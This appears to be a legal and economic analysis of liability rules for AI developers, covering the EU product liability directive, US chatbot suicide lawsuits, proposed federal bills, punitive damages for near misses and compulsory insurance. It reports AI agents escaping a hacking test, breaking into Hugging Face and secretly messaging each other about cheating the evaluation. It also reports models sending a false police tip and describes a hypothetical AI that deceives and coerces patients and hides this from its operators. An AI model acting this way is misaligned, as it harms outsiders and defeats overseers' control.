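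Courts may also judge new technology more harshly than old. Galasso and Luo cite an experiment in which judges preferred products with familiar dangers to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. The maker of a self-driving car that caused half as many accidents as human drivers could still lose more lawsuits if juries found the car's mistakes strange. Under negligence, a developer that tries a better but unfamiliar safety method also takes a legal risk when courts treat industry custom as proof of care.

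The medical device studies suggest that this kind of damage happens but can be avoided. The worst case came from uncertainty about whether suppliers would be liable for products they didn't control, and DuPont spent $40m on legal costs without making anything safer. Clear rules about who is responsible for each type of precaution could reduce such costs without making developers less careful. These rules would be hardest to write for misuse, where a developer, a deployer and a criminal may all have contributed to the same harm.

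## Liability law for AI developers in the European Union and the United States

A new European Union directive makes companies strictly liable for some of the harm their software causes. The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI, so victims rely mainly on state rules about negligence and defective products, which courts developed for other technologies. Both systems exclude some of the harm an AI developer could do to outsiders, particularly financial losses to businesses.

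### Software as a product in the European Union

Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 product liability law under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive defines software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and its introductory text names AI systems as an example. The developer counts as the manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless it is developed or supplied as part of a commercial activity, for example by a company that charges for it.

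Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. If a state is late, its courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a victim cannot sue a private company under the directive alone. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. A model released earlier generally stays under the 1985 rules unless its developer later modifies it substantially.

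A victim has to prove that a defect in the product caused them damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, foreseeable uses, cybersecurity requirements and any ability of the product to keep learning after its release. This test is closer to negligence than the term "strict liability" suggests, because a court still has to decide how safe a chatbot should be.

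If a travel agency builds a chatbot on a developer's model, and a flaw in the model makes the chatbot defective, both companies can be liable, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. A developer outside the EU is liable too, and the victim can also sue the product's importer. Developers cannot use contracts to avoid liability to victims. A developer owes the same amount even if someone else contributed to the damage, such as a hacker who exploited a weakness in the software.

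A developer has a defence against liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the developer knew. If the developer still controls and updates the model, the defect must have remained undiscoverable throughout the time it had control. Even so, the developer of a frontier model might avoid paying for harm from a dangerous behaviour that no existing test could have revealed, and such behaviour may well cause the worst accidents.

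### How the directive makes proof easier

The directive helps victims, who seldom have the developer's test results, in several steps:

1. The victim presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
3. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
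4. Once the victim has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes them.
6. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a patient falls ill. The patient's records and the conversation should be enough to obtain the developer's tests. If those tests showed frequent dosing errors, the patient could prove the defect directly. If nobody can explain why the model gave that answer, the fifth step matters. Much will depend on how readily national courts accept that a difficulty is "excessive", since the directive sets no fixed threshold.

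### Which losses count in Europe

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so companies cannot recover their own losses. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. A victim can recover wages lost because of an injury, but financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy alone does not give rise to a claim.

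Under the directive, victims also no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage, and member states can no longer cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect. The old law allowed a cap of €70m or more.

Excluding business losses could change a developer's behaviour. Suppose that two-thirds of the $18bn in harm from the example developer's model were business losses. The directive would then make the developer liable for only $6bn. Adding its own loss of $2bn, an accident would cost it $8bn, which is just enough to make it choose the basic programme but far less than the $16.7bn needed for the extended one. Businesses could still sue under national negligence law, but without the directive's help with evidence.

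### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help these other claimants too. It would have applied to claims under national laws that require fault. Both companies and individuals could have used it, and it would have covered every type of loss that national law compensates, including the effects of discrimination.

The proposal had two main provisions. The first would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, and presume a breach of duty if a company refused. The second would have required courts, under certain conditions, to presume a link between a company's fault and the AI system's output. The victim would first have had to show that the company had broken a duty meant to prevent the damage, and that the breach had probably influenced the output. For systems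 outside the high-risk class, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

Suppose a developer skipped a legally required test and its agent then deleted a company's customer records. The company would have had to prove that the developer skipped the test and that the agent deleted the records. It might not have had to prove that skipping the test caused the agent's behaviour, which is probably the hardest part to prove.

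The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses lose the most from the withdrawal because they cannot claim compensation under the 2024 Product Liability Directive. But the proposal would not have introduced strict liability.

### Negligence and product liability in American states

An American victim usually sues under state law. A product liability claim requires the AI system to be a product. Courts are unsure whether AI models qualify, according to Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter AI laws. An influential summary of American law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, defines products as tangible goods and other things that companies distribute and people use in a similar way. A chatbot that millions of people use in the same form seems to fit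 this description. A system that a developer builds for one bank looks more like a service, so the bank would normally have to prove negligence.

Another difficulty, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, is that a system that continues to learn after release has no fixed design, so a chatbot could be safe at launch and become harmful later. A court would then have to decide which version to judge.

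Negligence law applies whether or not AI is a product, but it often excludes purely financial losses. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles but suffered no injury or property damage. Similarly, if a faulty AI agent shut down a payment network for a day, thousands of shops might lose sales and have no claim against the developer.

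Companies are less likely to escape liability by blaming the AI system itself. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that a leading summary of agency law treats a computer program as its user's instrument. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal similarly held Air Canada liable for incorrect information from its chatbot, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own answers. California has gone further, and since January 2026 its Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

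Treating an AI agent as an employee would not necessarily help victims. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable for an employee's act only if the act is a tort. A program has no legal duties to break, so it cannot commit a tort. The victim therefore usually has to show that the company itself was at fault, for example because it gave the agent too much access or failed to monitor it.

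Developers also use contracts to move liability to their customers. According to Dickinson Wright, one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause can stop a customer from suing the developer, but it doesn't bind anyone outside the contract. If a customer's AI agent damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital could still sue the developer, which might then ask the customer to reimburse it.

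### The chatbot cases

The best-known American cases concern chatbots and suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court after her 14-year-old son, who had used the chatbot heavily, took his own life. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution.

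The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death. The ruling is still useful to other claimants, but it came from a trial court, whose decisions do not bind other judges. A month before the settlement, the legal blog Drug & Device Law (2025) noted that no court had yet decided who was liable in any of the chatbot cases.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide brought similar claims against a frontier developer. They alleged that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings, and that OpenAI was negligent. OpenAI denied responsibility that November and argued, among other things, that the boy had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. This defence raises the question, left open in *Garcia*, of how far a developer must protect users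 who ignore its rules. A court might expect a developer to foresee such misuse, particularly by teenagers.

Both cases involve a physical injury to an identifiable user of a product on sale to the public. They are therefore good tests of product liability, but they offer little guidance on accidents that harm people other than users or that happen before release.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

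The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was an accident of this other kind. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks when several hundred agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), an independent review found that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 secret messages about how to cheat in the evaluation. Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents were responsible and attributed the intrusion mainly to a research model it used only internally.

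OpenAI had developed the models and was running them itself, so a court would not need to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer. OpenAI's admission should also make it easier than usual to prove that the agents caused the intrusion. Hugging Face would still have to bring its claim under one of several legal categories.

| Legal basis | What Hugging Face would have to prove | Main difficulty | Losses that count |
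|---|---|---|---|
| Federal hacking law | Intentional access without authorisation, and at least $5,000 in losses | OpenAI did not direct the agents to attack Hugging Face | Investigation, repairs and income lost while services were down |
| California hacking law | Knowing access without permission, and some damage or loss | What OpenAI knew at the time | Damage to systems and data, and the cost of checking them |
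| Negligence | Duty, lack of reasonable care, causation and loss | What counts as reasonable containment | Property damage and resulting costs, but often not purely financial loss |
| Product liability | A defective product that caused the harm | OpenAI had not sold or released the main model | Injury and damage to other property |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | That testing such models belongs in this category, and that it caused the harm | Courts have traditionally reserved the category for physical dangers such as blasting | Mainly injury and property damage |

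The federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, seems a weak basis for a claim because it requires intent and rules out civil claims for negligently designed software. Negligence looks more promising, because OpenAI had deliberately instructed its models to attempt advanced attacks inside the test and could foresee that a containment failure might hurt others. But Hugging Face would need evidence about the safeguards, and it might also have to persuade a court that unauthorised access to data was property damage and not merely an expense.

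Liability under California's hacking law depends on what OpenAI knew. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit that sued the company on 29 September, alleges that OpenAI already knew of agents running out of control without proper safeguards. Proof of this would make the case much stronger, because a company that keeps agents running after learning that they attack other people's computers can less easily claim that the next attack was unexpected. The ban on blaming an autonomous AI system removes one defence, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI had the necessary knowledge.

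Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST's complaint names OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants. LASST also has to show that it is entitled to sue. It relies on California's unfair competition law, which normally requires private claimants to have lost money or property, and it has said that, as far as it knows, it was not hacked itself. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. LASST has asked for an order to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's systems without permission. It could not obtain damages even if it won, because the law does not allow them for private claimants.

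Hugging Face, the victim with the most obvious claim, indicated that it would not sue. LASST's founder told Politico that this, together with Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, had persuaded him that somebody else should sue. A company may have good commercial reasons not to sue an important partner, but its decision removes part of liability's financial deterrent. OpenAI has notified dozens of other organisations about its agents' activities, but many of them may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit.

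State governments can partly fill this gap. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported in November that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the intrusion. An attorney general can enforce the unfair competition law without having lost money and can seek up to $2,500 for each violation. The total penalty would depend heavily on how a court counted violations, since even 1,000 of them would cost OpenAI at most $2.5m.

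Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Dickinson Wright, the state wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party. Such an order could cost a frontier developer far more than damages for a single intrusion.

Even if the intrusion had happened after December 2026, the new European directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because Hugging Face is a company, its systems and data served professional purposes, and the main model had never reached the market. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive could have made a negligence claim in Europe easier, but only if Hugging Face had proved a relevant breach of duty.

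### Federal proposals in the United States

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to clarify developers' liability. The proposals differ in whether a careful developer would still have to pay damages.

| Proposal | Rule | Defendants | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Negligent design or warnings, broken warranties, and strict liability for unreasonably dangerous defects | Developers, and deployers that substantially alter or misuse a system | Introduced in 2025 |
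| Trump America AI Act (Blackburn) | Negligence, strict liability and warranty claims | Developers, and deployers that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system | Discussion draft of March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Liability for hacking after reckless use or a failure to provide reasonable safeguards | Operators and developers of AI agents | Announced in October 2026 |
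| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Liability for harm even if the developer took reasonable care | Developers | Draft released in October 2026 |

A bill announced by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make AI developers liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to provide reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A recklessness test would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that causes hacking damage. Developers and operators could both face criminal as well as civil liability. The bill appears stricter on developers than Hawley's own description of his plan, which was liability for reckless design and reckless deployment. In law, recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, which is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness.

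This bill would fit the Hugging Face case well. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities at the time, so it could hardly deny knowing about them, and the dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not help a patient who received dangerous advice from a chatbot.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). It would also hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Hawley–Murphy bill, by contrast, would not make a developer with reasonable safeguards liable.

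Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft has the broadest list of losses. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026) lists property damage, physical injury, financial and reputational harm, and psychological anguish. A business that lost only money might therefore have a claim that it would not have under the EU directive or many states' negligence laws. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", victims would not have to prove that a better one existed. Developers and deployers that both contributed to the harm would be jointly liable, and courts could not enforce contracts that unreasonably limited liability. The draft is nearly 300 pages long and also covers copyright, child safety and data centres, which gives opponents many reasons to reject it.

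Senate negotiators have discussed a more direct approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes an unpublished draft from September that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The draft would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, which could prevent harm that a later lawsuit could not repair.

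A law's wording can easily leave out accidents during development. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, would let the federal government order dangerous systems to slow down or stop. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing. The intrusion began inside a test with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

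### The administration's preference for existing law

The Trump administration says that existing liability law is sufficient. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that making creators liable for what they build was the best way to guarantee safety. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, has also argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Trump has added that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of control (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

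On 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It had just emerged that Anthropic's models had sent a false tip to police during testing. The group said it would not tolerate delays but did not specify any penalty, so its warning does little to help developers estimate their possible losses.

Several experts doubt that current law is adequate. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give. Weil warned that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". He is most concerned about laws that require intent, because the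 agent is not a legal person and the people behind it may not have wanted or expected the act.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that state tort law was flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. He also saw a role for the Federal Trade Commission's powers against unfair and deceptive practices, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication at the University of California, Davis, has proposed tracing responsibility through the choices people make about an AI system's goals, training, deployment, instructions and monitoring. He thinks a developer's inability to predict every output should not excuse known kinds of failure, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI*.

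These views are partly compatible. Negligence law can make a developer liable for failing to contain an agent, even if hacking law cannot. Ohm is confident in tort law but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Courts could take years to establish what reasonable care requires, and settlements like the one in *Garcia* leave the question unresolved. An administration that wants liability to replace regulation therefore has a good reason to support a clearer statute.

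The midterm elections have improved the prospects for a federal AI liability law in the United States. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress begins, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support a liability law even if every Democrat did.

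Hawley could be one of them, but Trump could veto the bill. Overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and up to 290 in the House. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Trump still opposed measures that might hinder the industry. He would be more likely to sign a liability statute than most AI rules if he saw it as a way to apply the principle that Bessent had defended in Congress.

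## Damages larger than a developer can pay

Even under a clear liability statute, victims can't collect money that a developer doesn't have. A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a company acts as if an accident could cost no more than its assets. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything they own. Shavell's examples include an electricity company with assets of $100m that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

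Suppose the example developer can lose at most $5bn in an accident, including the $2bn it would lose anyway. Victims could then collect only $3bn of their $18bn in losses. Under strict liability, the developer's expected cost is $50m with no safety programme, $60m with the basic one and $95m with the extended one, so it would choose no programme. As before, it would choose the extended programme only if it could lose more than about $16.7bn. A developer with Anthropic's revenue can probably lose more than $5bn, but the most serious accidents could do far more than $20bn of harm.

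The limit also affects whether the developer releases the model. If the model would earn $120m, and this was its whole value to society, a developer with $5bn at stake would release it without a safety programme and expect to keep $70m. The expected cost of the release is $200m, so society would lose $80m on average.

When damages exceed what a developer can pay, negligence gives a stronger incentive than strict liability, because a careful company escapes liability altogether. If courts treated the extended programme as reasonable care, the example developer would choose it once it could lose about $9.3bn. If it could lose only $5bn, it would still do nothing, because the extended programme would cost it $86m in total and doing nothing only $50m. A less demanding court that accepted the basic programme as reasonable care would then get a better result, because the developer would run that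 programme at a cost of $42m.

A judgment-proof developer also has little reason to limit the size of an accident. Weil argues in Noema that once an award would bankrupt a company, further harm makes no difference to its finances. If an emergency shutdown system could cut the damage from the example developer's model from $20bn to $10bn, then at a 1% probability of an accident it would save society $100m on average. It would save the developer nothing, because the developer would lose its $5bn either way. Dari Mattiacci (2003) similarly found that the effect of limited assets depends largely on the type of precaution.

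### Punitive damages for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) calls some harm "practically non-compensable". This includes human extinction, harm so disruptive that the legal system stops working, and harm too expensive for the company and its insurers. Compensatory damages can't deter these disasters because courts couldn't make the developer pay for them afterwards, so Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases. If a model causes a modest accident in a way that suggests a catastrophe was possible, the developer would pay for the victims' losses and also for the catastrophic risk it took.

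Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages S that each victim receives:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm that nobody could practically be made to pay for, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the model.
- CP is the victim's own compensatory damages.
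- CT is the total expected harm from the model for which courts could award compensation.
- EP measures how closely the victim's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the victim's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of this measure across all the compensable harm.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its operators. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn, so N is $2bn. Each patient suffered 1% of the compensable harm, so each receives 1% of N, or $20m,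 in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

In that case every injury has the same connection to the larger risk. Suppose instead that deception injured 50 of the patients (an EP of 1) and an ordinary software error injured the other 50 (an EP of 0.2). The average EP would be 0.6. Each deceived patient would receive about $33.3m and each of the others about $6.7m, but the developer would still pay $2bn. The last part of the formula therefore determines how the money is divided and doesn't change the total, even if all the injuries have only a weak connection to the catastrophic risk.

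A payment of $20m for a $100,000 injury would be a windfall for the plaintiff. Weil suggests diverting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. The developer would still pay the same amount.

### How often small accidents have to happen

The size of the award should depend on how likely the small accident was. In the drug trial, the developer pays the $2bn award only if patients are harmed and sue. If there was a 10% chance of this when the system was released, the award would have added only $200m to the developer's expected costs, a tenth of the risk the developer created.

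The formula corrects for this if CT is the harm a court would have expected in advance. CT would then be $1m instead of $10m, and the total award would rise to $20bn. But Weil also suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm the system actually did, which would give the lower award. The higher award would provide the right incentive, but few companies could pay it, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

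Victims could collect only $3bn from the example developer after a disaster, leaving $15bn of the harm unpaid. The expected unpaid harm is $150m with no safety programme, $90m with the basic one and $45m with the extended one. This example assumes that near misses, meaning small accidents with the same cause, are always ten times as likely as the disaster, and it leaves out the small damage they do. Punitive damages of $1.5bn for each near miss then add exactly the expected unpaid harm to the developer's expected costs, and the extended programme becomes cheapest again, at $140m.

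If near misses were only twice as likely as the disaster, the award would have to be $7.5bn, which the developer couldn't pay. In this example, the scheme works fully only if near misses are at least three times as likely as the disaster.

Weil accepts that his proposal works poorly if developers expect few near misses. He points out in his AXRP interview that the near misses don't have to happen, because expecting to pay damages for them is enough to change a developer's behaviour. He thinks near misses are plausible because a badly aligned model may pursue a narrow goal without trying to avoid later discovery, or may attempt something ambitious and fail. A model capable enough to hide its behaviour until it could do great damage would cause no near misses beforehand.

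### Estimating risks that never materialised

To set N, a court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil proposes that experts first test whether a model could cause a particular disaster, then estimate how likely that would be. Adding up the expected harm from each scenario gives a minimum for N, because the experts may have missed some. The experts would have to judge the risk as it appeared when the developer made its decision. A near miss is evidence that the model was dangerous, but it also makes a later catastrophe from that model less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw it.

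Weil's main reply to doubts about these estimates is that every policy to reduce AI risk depends on some view of how large the risk is. A regulator has to decide before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can examine an actual failure. Juries already put figures on pain and suffering, and he argues that their estimates don't need to be precise as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low.

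This reply is persuasive as a comparison with regulation, but random errors matter more when a company has limited assets. Suppose the correct award is $4bn, and half of all juries would award $1bn and the other half $7bn, so the average award is correct. A developer that can pay at most $5bn expects to pay only $3bn, because it pays the low awards in full but only $5bn of the high ones.

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested reducing juries' discretion with a set formula that would raise damages for each warning sign on a checklist that was present. Weil objects that many of the signs are matters of degree and that counting them equally is arbitrary. He would welcome a simpler formula if someone found one that tracked the risk well, and notes that legislators could make it binding on juries.

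### Suppressing the evidence instead of the danger

A developer could also avoid punitive damages by preventing small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it might train a model not to deceive customers in ways they would notice, while leaving the tendency to deceive intact. Under Weil's formula, preventing only some of the compensable harm would save the developer nothing, because the same N would be divided among fewer victims. The developer would avoid punitive damages only by eliminating all of that harm.

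That protection weakens when the developer has limited assets. If the example developer ran no safety programme but reduced the chance of a near miss to 1%, the same as the chance of the disaster, the correct award would be $15bn. The developer could pay only $5bn, so its expected punitive damages would fall from $150m to $50m. Suppressing near misses would then be cheaper than the extended programme if the suppression cost less than $40m. Weil acknowledges that this kind of failure is a real possibility, though he sees no strong reason to expect it.

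Liability can also discourage developers from looking for dangers. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that developers may investigate and disclose less if their findings can be used against them in court. He considers this particularly worrying because society relies heavily on these companies to discover the risks. Weil's definition of N includes information that a developer should have had, so ignorance would not be a complete defence. Still, a victim can more easily prove a 0.2% risk that a developer wrote down than one it never tried to measure.

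### American limits on punitive damages

Current US law would block most of these awards. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness. In 2003 the Supreme Court also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy the Constitution. The patients in Weil's example would receive 200 times their compensation. An award of nine times their compensation would be $90m, less than 5% of the $2bn risk.

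Some precedents are more favourable. In 1993 the court upheld punitive damages 526 times as large as the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But that defendant had acted in bad faith. In 2007 the court also ruled that juries may not punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, who would include most potential victims of an AI catastrophe.

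Weil argues that the malice requirement has little to do with deterrence. Ordinary damages can be too low even when nobody acted maliciously, for example when most victims never sue. Economists made this argument decades ago and courts did not adopt it, so he doesn't expect judges to drop the requirement on their own. State legislatures could remove it, and a statute might answer part of the constitutional objection by giving developers fair warning. It is less clear whether a statute could get around the 2007 ruling.

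### Compulsory insurance

Insurance makes a developer pay for a possible disaster before it happens, as a Pigouvian tax does. But a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it voluntarily. Without a safety programme, the example developer would pay $180m to insure fully against the $18bn of harm to outsiders, even if the insurer added nothing for expenses or profit. The policy would protect only the $3bn that victims could otherwise collect from the developer, and that protection is worth $30m. The remaining five-sixths of the premium would cover losses that the developer wouldn't bear anyway.

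If the law required developers to carry insurance for the full damages, the result would depend on how the insurer set the premium. For each programme, the table shows the sum of its cost, the premium and the developer's own expected losses.

| Safety programme | No insurance, $5bn at stake | Premium that follows the risk | Developer's total with that premium | Developer's total with a flat premium of $180m |
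|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50m | $180m | $200m | $200m |
| Basic | $60m | $108m | $150m | $222m |
| Extended | $95m | $54m | $140m | $266m |
| Maximal | $212.5m | $45m | $250m | $385m |

If the premium varies with the developer's risk, the extended programme is the cheapest option, as it would be under a Pigouvian tax. If the premium is flat, the developer does nothing. Compulsory insurance at a flat premium can even weaken precautions, because it protects assets that the developer would otherwise be afraid to lose. A developer with $8bn at stake would choose the basic programme if uninsured, but would do nothing if insured at a flat premium. Shavell proved in general that compulsory full cover leads to the right precautions if insurers can observe them, and to none if they can't.

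A flat premium still discourages releases that aren't worth their risk. At a total cost of $200m, the developer would hold back a model that earned $120m. But it would also hold back one that earned $190m, which would be worth releasing with the extended programme.

Insurers don't have to observe everything that affects risk. The example developer would still choose the extended programme if premiums reflected more than about four-fifths of the true difference in risk between programmes, just as it would if a tax were slightly too low.

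Weil proposes that the amount of insurance required should rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), a Harvard Law School notice for one of his talks, lists this among the main parts of his current framework. A regulator would decide how much harm a model could do, and the developer could release it only with enough insurance or capital of its own. This also answers the objection that liability won't deter a developer who doesn't believe in the danger, since an insurer with a different view of the risk would still charge for it.

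A simpler rule would require developers to hold large assets. Shavell objects that this would exclude companies that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. A developer with the extended programme might easily afford a $54m premium without having $18bn in assets.

### What insurers know about AI risk

Insurers find it easier to check equipment than behaviour. In Shavell's nuclear example, an insurer can see whether a plant has a safety device but may not know how well the company trains its operators. An AI insurer would have the same difficulty checking how a developer's staff behave as a court or an auditor would.

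Insurers have almost no data on AI disasters, so they can't set premiums from past claims, as they do when they charge more to drivers with many accidents. Even 100 releases without a disaster wouldn't settle how large the risk is, because that would happen about 37% of the time if the true risk per model were 1%, and 74% of the time if it were 0.3%. An insurer would need about 300 releases without a disaster to rule out a 1% risk with 95% confidence, and by then the early models' record would be weak evidence about the latest ones. Insurers would therefore have to base premiums on the same tests and expert judgements as a risk-based tax.

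Unsettled liability law also makes the risk harder to insure, because an insurer has to estimate both the chance of an accident and the chance that its customer would be liable for it.

Losses from AI may also come all at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies to companies that use AI, each with a 1% chance of a $10m claim. It expects to pay $100m. If the accidents are independent, total claims will rarely exceed $200m. If all the companies use the same model and a fault in it would affect them all at once, the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $10bn. The expected cost is still $100m, but the insurer needs about fifty times as much in reserve.

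Investors would charge for keeping that money available. If they wanted 3% a year to back an $18bn policy, the charge alone would be $540m, ten times the expected harm under the extended programme. It would be similar for every programme, so it wouldn't discourage safety work, but it could prevent a useful release. An insurer that kept too little in reserve would itself be judgment-proof, and could be careless about the largest losses because it wouldn't pay them in full.

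### Whether insurers make their customers safer

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can do much of a regulator's work by varying premiums, refusing cover, requiring precautions, inspecting customers and learning from claims. Unlike public officials, insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often have weak reasons to use these tools. An insurer can profit from a dangerous customer if the premium is high enough. If an insurer pays for research into preventing accidents, its rivals can use the results, so safety knowledge is a public good for insurers as well as developers.

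Fuel tanks provide some of the best evidence for the optimistic view. A public fund in Michigan once paid to clean up leaks from underground tanks. When the state closed it, owners turned to private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated in 2011 that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%, which supports the idea that premiums have to follow the risk. But insurers could check a tank's age and construction, and they had learned from thousands of earlier leaks which features mattered.

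Frontier AI seems closer to the conditions that worry Abraham and Schwarcz, at least for catastrophes. An insurer might collect premiums for many years before learning from a disaster that its standards were too low. It could do better with frequent failures, such as a customer service agent making unauthorised refunds, because it could soon use the claims to correct its mistakes. The free-rider problem might also be smaller in frontier AI than in most industries, since a single group of insurers could cover all the developers and keep the benefit of its own research.

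### The AI insurance market in 2025 and 2026

Many existing insurance policies neither mentioned nor excluded AI, so insurers could end up covering risks they hadn't priced, and some responded by withdrawing coverage. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

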